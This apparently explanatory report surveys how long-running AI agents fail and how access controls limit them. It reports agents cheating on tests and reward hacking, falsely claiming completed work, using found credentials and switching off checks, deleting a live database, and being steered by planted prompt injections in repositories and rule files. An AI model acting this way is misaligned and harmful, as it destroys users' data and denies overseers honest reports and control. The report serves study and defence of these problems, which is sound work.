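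One reason for the clustering is that an agent's mistakes stay in its context and can prompt similar mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. The paper examines annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it could no longer succeed. In one, the agent reworded its search and paged through irrelevant results in an endless loop. The paper estimates that about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household chores) fit this pattern. The estimates are rough because people can often disagree about which step was wrong.

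The formula also gives every step the same weight, although a bad plan can spoil everything after it while a bad search may waste only a few seconds. Anthropic told the planner in its three-agent harness to avoid detailed technical decisions because any error in them would carry into the code built on them. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic harness with this problem. Its opening session could list hundreds of features, and later sessions had to carry out any mistaken design decisions in the list.

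Early mistakes are also hard to trace. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find errors in records of agents' runs. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' accuracy at locating the first error fell more than their accuracy at judging individual steps. An agent that finds a wrong total at step 90 may therefore correct the total without fixing the earlier mistake that caused it.

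### Losing the goal

As the context fills, the original request becomes a smaller part of the model's input, and models tend to lose coherence. Prabaker and Wilson warn that the summaries that replace older steps can also drift from what happened.

Rules are especially easy to lose when the context is compressed. *The Horizon Gap* points out that a compression method designed to keep whatever helps with the task gives no priority to a constraint that never comes up until the agent violates it. The rule "Don't contact customers directly" would be irrelevant to most of the work on the complaints report, so a summary of that work could easily omit it.

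Rules that apply to the current task survive better. In an experiment in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026), one model turned a set of programming rules into a design document, and a second model wrote code from it, sometimes with the original rules as well. Claude Opus followed 94.4 per cent of the rules either way, and DeepSeek followed 98.5 per cent with the original rules and 95.8 per cent without them. The experiment had only about a dozen runs per condition and a single handover. A design document is also likely to mention the rules for the code it describes, so the result is weak evidence about rules that become relevant only after several summaries.

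The usual remedy is to keep a record of the work outside the conversation. In a harness that Prabaker and Wilson describe, a file lists every feature and whether it passes its tests. Each new session starts with an empty context, reads the progress record, checks that the program still runs, and picks a single unfinished feature. The agent doesn't have to remember what it has finished, but the record has to contain everything the next session needs.

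### Stopping early

Some models start wrapping up when they estimate that they are near their context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". The tendency was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that summarizing the older steps was not enough, and Anthropic had to clear the context and start a new agent from written notes.

But agents also stop early when they have plenty of context left. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of proofs. Each task's files fitted within every model's context. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent or a subagent. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. Claude Fable 5 did best, opening every file in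 47 runs out of 100.

Selective reading can be sensible, and a person might skip files too, but an agent that does so has to judge a file irrelevant without opening it. When Smyth and colleagues required the agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, the agents covered more of the files.

A harness can also end a run too soon if it relies on the agent to report its progress. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes a set-up that stopped a run when a progress marker was missing. Missing markers ended 22.7 per cent of runs, typically while the agent was still asking for clarification, whereas premature claims of completion ended only 1.6 per cent. The paper recommends that the harness determine the task's state from recorded events where it can, and treat the agent's reports as diagnostic evidence.

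### Cheating on the task

An agent cheats when it satisfies the grader in a way the user would reject. The grader can be a test suite, a score or a person who skims the result. Researchers often call such cheating reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

If the agent fixing the failing tests in auth.ts changes the login code in good faith and breaks password resets, which no test covers, it has made an honest mistake. If it adds a line that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer, it has cheated, because the tests pass and the login is still broken. If the user asked only for passing tests, and the agent updated a test it reasonably took to be out of date, the specification is at fault because it left unclear whether to trust the tests or the code. Specification satisficing,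 in which an agent talks itself into a looser reading of a requirement, is harder to classify, but it doesn't depend on exploiting a grader.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut to a goal as cheating, whatever the model's motive. Every model that AISI tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks attempted it. In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

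The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

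| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one of its examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using. That agent crossed a boundary, but it's not obvious that it fooled a grader. Agents may also have fewer chances to cheat on ordinary office tasks than in these scenarios.

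Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges with three different prompts. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges but solved only 26.1 per cent legitimately. Many looked up published solutions or read the answer from the test infrastructure. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt. The models that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the infrastructure.

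### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share a code repository can copy each other's shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing or bypassing the tests, and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore follow the instructions only by submitting a solution that failed the test or by reporting the problem.

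Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which the harness labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Stating the acceptance rule also increased cheating among lone agents, who had no teammates' work to copy. After reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence.

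Agents seem to treat the label partly as permission. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. It probably stayed that high because a cheat also shows other agents a method that works. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Rejecting bad work is therefore not enough if other agents can still read it.

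Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

The habit also carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the next problem in that conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

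In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6-Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The other OpenAI models tested were also susceptible, to varying degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Anthropic models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

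### Reporting success that did not happen

After an unattended run, many users read only the agent's closing message. Smyth and colleagues compared such messages with records of what the agents had read. When an agent had not read every file, it explicitly claimed to have done so in 52.8 per cent of reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5 per cent, and admitted it in only about one in five. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A model judged what each message claimed, but software determined which files the agent had read.

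Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that can make changes as well as read information. An airline agent might tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the database contains no such refund. Of 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, 616 (about 6 per cent) ended with a false claim of success. These claims occurred in 45 per cent of failed airline runs and 47 per cent of failed retail runs, but in only 3 per cent of failed telecoms runs, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked. This suggests that independent checks prevent false claims, although the telecoms tasks differed in other ways too.

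Having another model read the record of the run doesn't solve this. Advani tested five models as judges on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the agents' confident closing language swayed them. A simple statistical classifier trained on the agents' wording reached 0.83.

Asking the agent directly isn't reliable either. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when questioned, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Tang found a much smaller bias when a model audited code against a list of rules. The model put compliance at 96.3 per cent, compared with 95.0 per cent from a rule-based program. Where the two disagreed, the model was too lenient 29 times and too strict 11 times. Tang discarded an earlier run that showed a far larger gap, after tracing the gap to a platform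 fault. So models may overstate compliance much more when they describe their own conduct than when they check code against explicit rules.

### What has improved with newer models

Claude has largely stopped showing context anxiety. Anthropic's article says most of it went away with Opus 4.5, while Prabaker said in the talk with Wilson that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Both models are now several releases old. Prabaker also reported that Opus 4.6 worked coherently on one build for two hours without having to take its features one at a time.

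Compounding errors have become less of an obstacle too. In the simple formula, an agent has a 50 per cent chance of a clean run when the number of steps is about 0.69 divided by its rate of unrepaired errors, so each doubling of METR's time horizon would mean that this rate had halved. The formula is too crude to measure the rate, but the rate is clearly falling. This is less reassuring for steps that nobody can undo, because the agent has to get them right the first time.

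Some developers' newer models cheat less. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the cheating rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1 per cent with Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including getting around controls, though this result comes from OpenAI's own test and covers more than cheating. AISI tested earlier models and found no clear trend between capability and cheating. It attributed much of the variation to how developers train their models. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will cheat less.

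Progress on false reports is less evident. GPT-5.6 Sol opened every file in 41 per cent of Smyth and colleagues' runs, compared with 22 per cent for the lighter GPT-5.6 Luna, but both gave misleading reports about 95 per cent of the time when they left files unread. Claude Opus 5 misled least often of the twelve models, but still did so in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews. These tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

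## What an agent is allowed to do and what it is able to do

The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's test had access to the file but no authority to delete it. An agent's access is everything its accounts, credentials and tools let it do, while its authority covers only what somebody has permitted. A computer can check access exactly because settings determine it. Authority is harder to check because it comes mostly from requests in ordinary language, and people leave much of it unstated.

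An agent that runs under an employee's account has all of the employee's access, but it has authority only for its task. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives permissions, and so the "unit of accountability" in a system. An employee and an agent on the same account are a single principal, so the system gives both the same permissions and records their actions under the same name.

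An agent may also be authorised to do something that it doesn't have the access to do. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer record that its credentials don't let it change, and the agent finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it. The agent has gained access, but the user's request didn't authorise it to use that password. A user also can't pass on authority they don't have. If a mistaken setting lets all staff open the payroll folder, the mistake doesn't authorise them or their agents to read it.

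An agent can therefore do harm while every technical control works as designed. Bhushan (2026) interprets a recent incident at AISI this way in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. They didn't have to escape from the sandbox, because their access already allowed them to do more than they were authorized to do.

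### A quarterly summary

Suppose a manager asks an AI office assistant to summarize the third quarter for the leadership meeting. The assistant runs under the manager's account, so it can open every file on the company's shared drive, change or delete most of them, and send email to anyone in the manager's name. The request authorizes very little of this.

| Action the assistant could take | Did the manager authorise it? |
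|---|---|
| Read the quarter's sales and cost figures | Yes |
| Write the summary in a new document | Yes |
| Read the payroll file to explain a rise in staff costs | Not mentioned |
| Email a colleague to ask for a missing figure | Not mentioned |
| Send the finished summary to the leadership team | Not mentioned |
| Correct an obvious error in the finance team's spreadsheet | Not mentioned, and probably not |
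| Delete old drafts to tidy the folder | No |
| Send the figures to somebody outside the company | No |

Someone who had worked at the company for a year could settle most of the unmentioned cases by knowing what is usually done there. The assistant has only the request, the company's standing instructions and a general idea of how offices work. If it treats everything unmentioned as forbidden, it will stop to ask so often that it saves the manager little work. Treating it all as permitted will eventually lead to an overeager action, such as sending out a draft that the manager wanted to check first. Where to draw the line depends on what could go wrong. Asking a colleague for a figure takes a minute of their time, but opening the payroll file puts salaries into the assistant's context, and they may then appear in the summary.

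US government guidance on AI agents covers unstated limits as well as stated ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise "explicit or implicit" limits on the task or on human oversight. By that definition, an assistant that circulated salaries could cause an incident even though nobody had told it not to.

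### Judging an action by its context

An action that is authorised one day can be a serious breach the next. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* that safeguards therefore can't work by checking whether an action looks harmful. They propose that a system answer four questions at every step.

- **Source.** Who issued the command, and may that person or system issue it?
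- **Task.** Did somebody with the right to do so authorise the overall objective?
- **Action.** Does this particular action serve the objective and stay within its scope?
- **Data.** May the information involved go where the action would send it?

If the manager tells the assistant to email the cost figures to the company's outside accountant, the email passes all four. The same email fails the first if the instruction comes from a line in a supplier's invoice.

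The second and third questions distinguish two kinds of overreach. A support agent investigating a failed login may reasonably check the account's settings. If it decides that the password policy is to blame and starts changing it for everyone, it has taken on a new task. An agent that deletes a production database to fix a storage overflow is still working on the right task, but has gone far beyond what the task permits.

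To support their argument, one of the researchers went through all 45 planted instructions in two standard security benchmarks and found a plausible innocent reason for each. Emailing a user's passport and bank details to an outsider, for example, could be part of a visa application through an agency that the user had hired. This shows that the action alone can't settle the question, but a plausible reason may still be unlikely. Another planted instruction was to transfer $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000, which a bank would be right to question. The four questions are also hard to automate, because a person or a program has to judge whether an action serves the task. Companies increasingly use a permission checker for this, but it can misjudge the scope too.

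### Least privilege

The traditional way to limit the damage is to restrict what an agent is able to do so that it more closely matches what it is allowed to do. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited this idea to David J. Edwards of the National Security Agency. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles, writing that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017).

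Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused. If the assistant could read only the two folders of quarterly figures and write only to its own document, it couldn't damage the finance team's spreadsheet, and the company could rule it out at once after a payroll leak.

Two other principles on the page also apply to agents. The system should deny access by default and allow only explicit exceptions, because a mistake then tends to cause a refusal, which people notice, rather than unauthorized access, which they may not. It should also check every access to every object, even if it has allowed the same access before.

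Least privilege can't completely close the gap between access and authority, because an assistant that may write to only one document can still write false figures in it. But most organisations grant far more access than least privilege would allow, and they are adding agents to systems where excess access was already normal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8 per cent had more privilege than they needed.

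### The confused deputy

A program may need all of its access and still use it for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were also in that directory.

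Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write. The compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy argues that no single line of code was at fault. The compiler couldn't refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It couldn't check for the system directory by name, because the directory didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some users might legitimately write there. The code was correct until the staff added the licence. After that, the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

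Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify a file and permit its use. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and each user would give it a ticket for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing records could not direct the compiler's output to them.

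An agent is in the same position as the compiler, but far more people supply it with text. The assistant uses the manager's access while it reads the manager's request, the company's instructions, and documents by colleagues, customers and suppliers. Siu and colleagues describe prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, because the agent uses its own authority to carry out a request from a source that has none. The same problem can occur without an attacker, for instance when the assistant reads "please forward to the board" in a colleague's note and does so.

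Capabilities would help, but less than they helped Tymshare. An assistant with tickets for only two folders couldn't open a payroll file stored elsewhere, no matter who asked. But a language model has no fixed rule for which ticket to use for which purpose, as a compiler does in its code. It reads the manager's request and the supplier's invoice as one text, so it may use a ticket from the manager to carry out instructions in the invoice.

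### Why the access a task needs is hard to know

Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what the job requires. An administrator can list a payroll program's permissions in advance because the program does the same thing every month. An agent works out its steps after it gets the request and revises them as it goes. The assistant may find halfway through that a footnote in the sales figures refers to a contract in a folder that nobody thought to give it access to.

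Parkinson and colleagues use a coding assistant connected to GitHub to illustrate the problem. With an older type of access key, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools in one repository to summarise that repository's open issues. Attackers can exploit this extra access. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A key restricted to reading that one public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write, and the one after that might involve another repository.

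Granting permissions by job role, as many companies do, doesn't solve this either. Under such a system, everyone in accounts gets the same set. Gupta, Arief and de Lemos, in *Agentic AI vs Non-Agentic AI*, consider role-based control insufficient for agents, whose operators may grant them broad permissions so that they can work autonomously. A general assistant does tasks from many jobs, so a role that covers all of them gives it more access than any single task needs.

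Agents also often fail to use narrower tools when they have them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that a tool's description covers what the tool does but seldom how much access it uses.

### How agents get their access today

Companies mostly give agents access by methods that they already used for people and ordinary software.

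- **The user's own account.** This takes no setting up, and the agent gets everything the user has.
- **A long-lived key.** The key is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. It may work for months, for the agent or for anyone who copies it.
- **A shared service account.** This is an account for software, often with broad permissions because several programs use it.
- **A delegated token.** The user or an administrator approves a limited grant, and the service issues a temporary credential for it. GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.
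- **A connector.** A separate program holds the credential for a company application and offers the agent a set of tools. Most now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

These methods overlap, and a connector may hold any of the other credentials. It can then use every permission that credential grants. A tool called "read report" may use a key that can also delete reports. Anyone who steals a token can use it until it expires. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting tokens.

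*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives an invented but believable example of the shared account. A company wants an agent to handle purchase requests and, to meet a deadline, lets it use an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's delegated authority and contracts awarded without competition. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The company then has to work out what happened from chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which is complete.

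### What a separate identity would add

The alternative is to give each agent its own identity, tied to a named person who answers for it. The company could then give the quarterly assistant access to two folders until Friday. If something went wrong, an administrator could revoke that access without locking the manager out. The audit log would also record that the assistant opened a file on the manager's behalf and for which task, instead of recording only that the manager opened it, as it would at present.

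Giving an agent a separate account achieves little without other controls. Bradshaw's purchasing agent didn't use an employee's account, but it lacked a named sponsor, narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and a declared limit on what it could do alone. An audit trail also has to record the task and the person behind it, because a log that lists only "agent 12" doesn't show what the agent was doing or for whom.

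Separate identities can even create new confused deputies. Suppose an assistant has its own permission to read the payroll file because the finance director uses the assistant, and a junior employee asks it about a colleague's salary. If the system checks only the assistant's permissions, the employee gets the answer. The system needs to check the employee's permissions too, and allow only what both may do. When an agent hands work to subagents, the same check has to apply at every step, so that no subagent gains access that the person who made the request didn't have.

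### The state of the standards

NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), released in February, is a draft concept paper for discussion. NIST proposes to demonstrate existing commercial products in its laboratory and turn the lessons into a practical guide, according to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. NIST (2026) took comments until April on how to identify agents, authorise them and audit what they do. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that still describes the project as "planned".

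Two blog posts have followed. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), drew on those comments. NIST describes many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* lists shared credentials, unchanging tokens and overly broad roles among them, and calls them "unfinished homework". The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

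Industry groups have been working on the same questions. In March the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) offered companies guidance. The same month, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used sign-in standards, told NIST that agents and their users expect finely detailed permissions from an infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

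The MCP specification has a section on authorisation, most recently in the version of 28 July 2026, but the company still has to choose the credential behind each connector. Some connectors also misuse a feature that lets them ask the user for information partway through a task. Captain Compliance warns that this can bring passwords into the conversation, where the agent could use them to impersonate the user. The specification advises against requesting sensitive material this way.

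According to Parkinson and colleagues, Microsoft's July 2026 guidance is that every agent should be a principal in its own right, with a dedicated identity and a specific scope. They consider the guidance sound but often hard to follow, because a general-purpose agent has no specific scope to write down.

### Letting access stretch and shrink

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more within limits its owner sets. Each extra permission is temporary and draws on a budget while the agent holds it. A separate program, the issuer, grants and withdraws the credentials. The organisation's security staff also set a ceiling, a list of combinations of permissions that no agent may hold, whatever its budget.

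The main combination on that list has three parts: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a channel through which the agent can send something out or change something. An agent can't unread a document, so the issuer counts everything it has had access to since the session began, including permissions that have since lapsed. The cost of holding extra access is:

```
cost per minute = s × sum of (power × h) over the extra permissions held
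s = 1 / (1 - share of the forbidden combination already present)
```

In their example, power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier *s* is 1.5 when one of the three parts is present and 3 when two are. The issuer refuses to grant the third. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

Suppose the coding assistant, which has already read public comments, has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together use 12. An agent that reads for six minutes, then asks for write access and gives up both permissions six minutes later, uses 93 units. One that takes both permissions at the start and holds them for 20 minutes uses 240. The agent can see these rates before it chooses, so it can work out that the more careful plan uses fewer units.

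In the second case, an attacker plants an instruction for the assistant to collect its user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests one private repository a minute and gets eight before too little of the budget is left for a ninth. The owner then sees a single request for 22 private repositories from an assistant that is supposed to be summarising issues. The ceiling blocks both of the assistant's attempts to publish, the second after its access to the private code has ended.

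These figures come from a short simulation with settings that Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the behaviour visible. They have not built the system, so nobody knows what it would cost to run or how often it would interrupt legitimate work. The idea of pricing access dates back at least to a 2004 report for the US intelligence community, which proposed risk tokens for staff. Later schemes relied on people saving their budgets for fear of an audit. An agent has no such fear, and nobody knows whether it would respond to prices at all. Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing visible prices with and without an enforced budget, to find out whether the prices or the enforcement changes how agents behave.

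The budget provides some protection however the agent responds, because it caps the total extra access over any period. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of five a minute, an agent could use at most 900 units in an hour unless its owner approved more. Holding 15 read permissions for the whole hour would use more than that, even at the lowest multiplier in the example. But the budget doesn't cap harm, because a leak can take seconds. The cap also fails if the agent can reach anything without going through the issuer, for example with a single forgotten key on a laptop.

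The ceiling would cause trouble in ordinary offices. An assistant that reads suppliers' emails, uses confidential figures and then sends its summary to the leadership team combines all three parts of the forbidden combination. The issuer would refuse the last step unless the owner approved an exception. That may well be the right step for a person to review, but many office tasks would need the same approval.

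### Testing whether a permission is needed

Another approach is to experiment, as *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does with rule files, which tell coding agents about a project's conventions. An attacker who can edit such a file can add their own instructions. In one example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the rule file tells it to upload an archive to an outside computer first.

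Aletheia uses a language model to translate the file's demands into separate permissions, which in the example are permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside computer. The agent does the task once in a sandbox with all three permissions, then three more times with a different one missing each time. The rule file stays the same throughout. If the renamed function passes its tests both with and without a permission, the task didn't need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file.

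Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the experiment and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. Each permission adds a run, which raises the cost.

The perfect score is less impressive because the test was narrow. Every file was tested with one model, GPT-5.5, on the same small renaming task, which needs almost nothing beyond permission to edit the code. Nearly any extra demand would therefore have been unnecessary, even a reasonable one such as permission to contact a server that the project uses for other work. The false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent would matter in practice because malicious files are presumably rare. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, a company would get about 35 false alarms for each real attack.

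The method also has some limits that a bigger experiment wouldn't remove. If two tools can do the same job, the agent needs only one of them, so Aletheia may find each unnecessary, and removing both could break the task. A restricted run can also fail because the agent made a mistake, so a failure doesn't prove that the permission was needed. Finally, the procedure requires a way to test whether the task succeeded, and the quarterly summary doesn't have one.

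Even a reliable test of what the agent needs wouldn't determine what it is allowed to do. The assistant might need the payroll file to explain the rise in staff costs, but the manager might still prefer a summary that leaves the rise unexplained.

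## Damage done without an attacker

An agent that has access to more than it is authorized to use can do serious damage while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands what the user wants, but takes a step towards it that the user would not approve.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges what its action will affect. It may take a shared database for a test copy, for example.
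- **Prompt injection.** An attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it had examples of overeager behaviour and honest mistakes from internal testing. It wrote that it did not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice.

### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

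In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote ones on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches and deleted those whose names matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

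Another agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other keys instead of asking for permission. A third agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, so the agent tried again with the check switched off. Overeager actions like these are hard to spot because they all would have helped with the task, and the agent's reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving that has gone too far.

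An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on a false belief. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a worse example, in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

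Asking what the agent would have done if it had known all the facts helps distinguish an honest mistake from overeagerness. An agent would presumably have left a job alone if it had known the job belonged to a colleague, but an overeager agent may use a key even when it knows the key is meant for another purpose. Better information therefore prevents honest mistakes, while an overeager agent needs clearer limits on its authority. Many cases are mixed. Anthropic counts the deletion of the branches as overeager but also attributes it to a misinterpreted instruction.

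### The PocketOS database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of Railway, a hosting company. The sequence below combines the founder's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), with Railway's, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

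1. **Task.** The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. **Inference.** It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, and assumed that this would affect only the test copy.
3. **Access.** It looked for a key that would let it do so and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task.
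4. **Missing limit.** Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume as soon as it received the request, with no confirmation and no way to undo it. The volume held the live data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. **Recovery.** PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the full database.

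The agent was overeager, because nobody had asked it to delete anything or to use that token. It also made an honest mistake about which data the volume held.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token's access. Crane says PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete live data. Crane also says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab says the token was account-wide, the broadest of four kinds of access, and that PocketOS could have chosen one limited to a single project or environment. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) adds that the token was long-lived and that the agent found it on a developer's machine.

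Crane and Abdelwahab are probably describing the same token, Crane by its purpose and Abdelwahab by what it could access. They do disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided the risk. A narrower token might not have been enough, because managing live web domains would presumably still have required access to the live environment. Of the four kinds of token, Abdelwahab describes only the one for outside apps as having fine-grained permissions.

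They also differ on the backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the recent ones were gone. Abdelwahab says the request had made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in.

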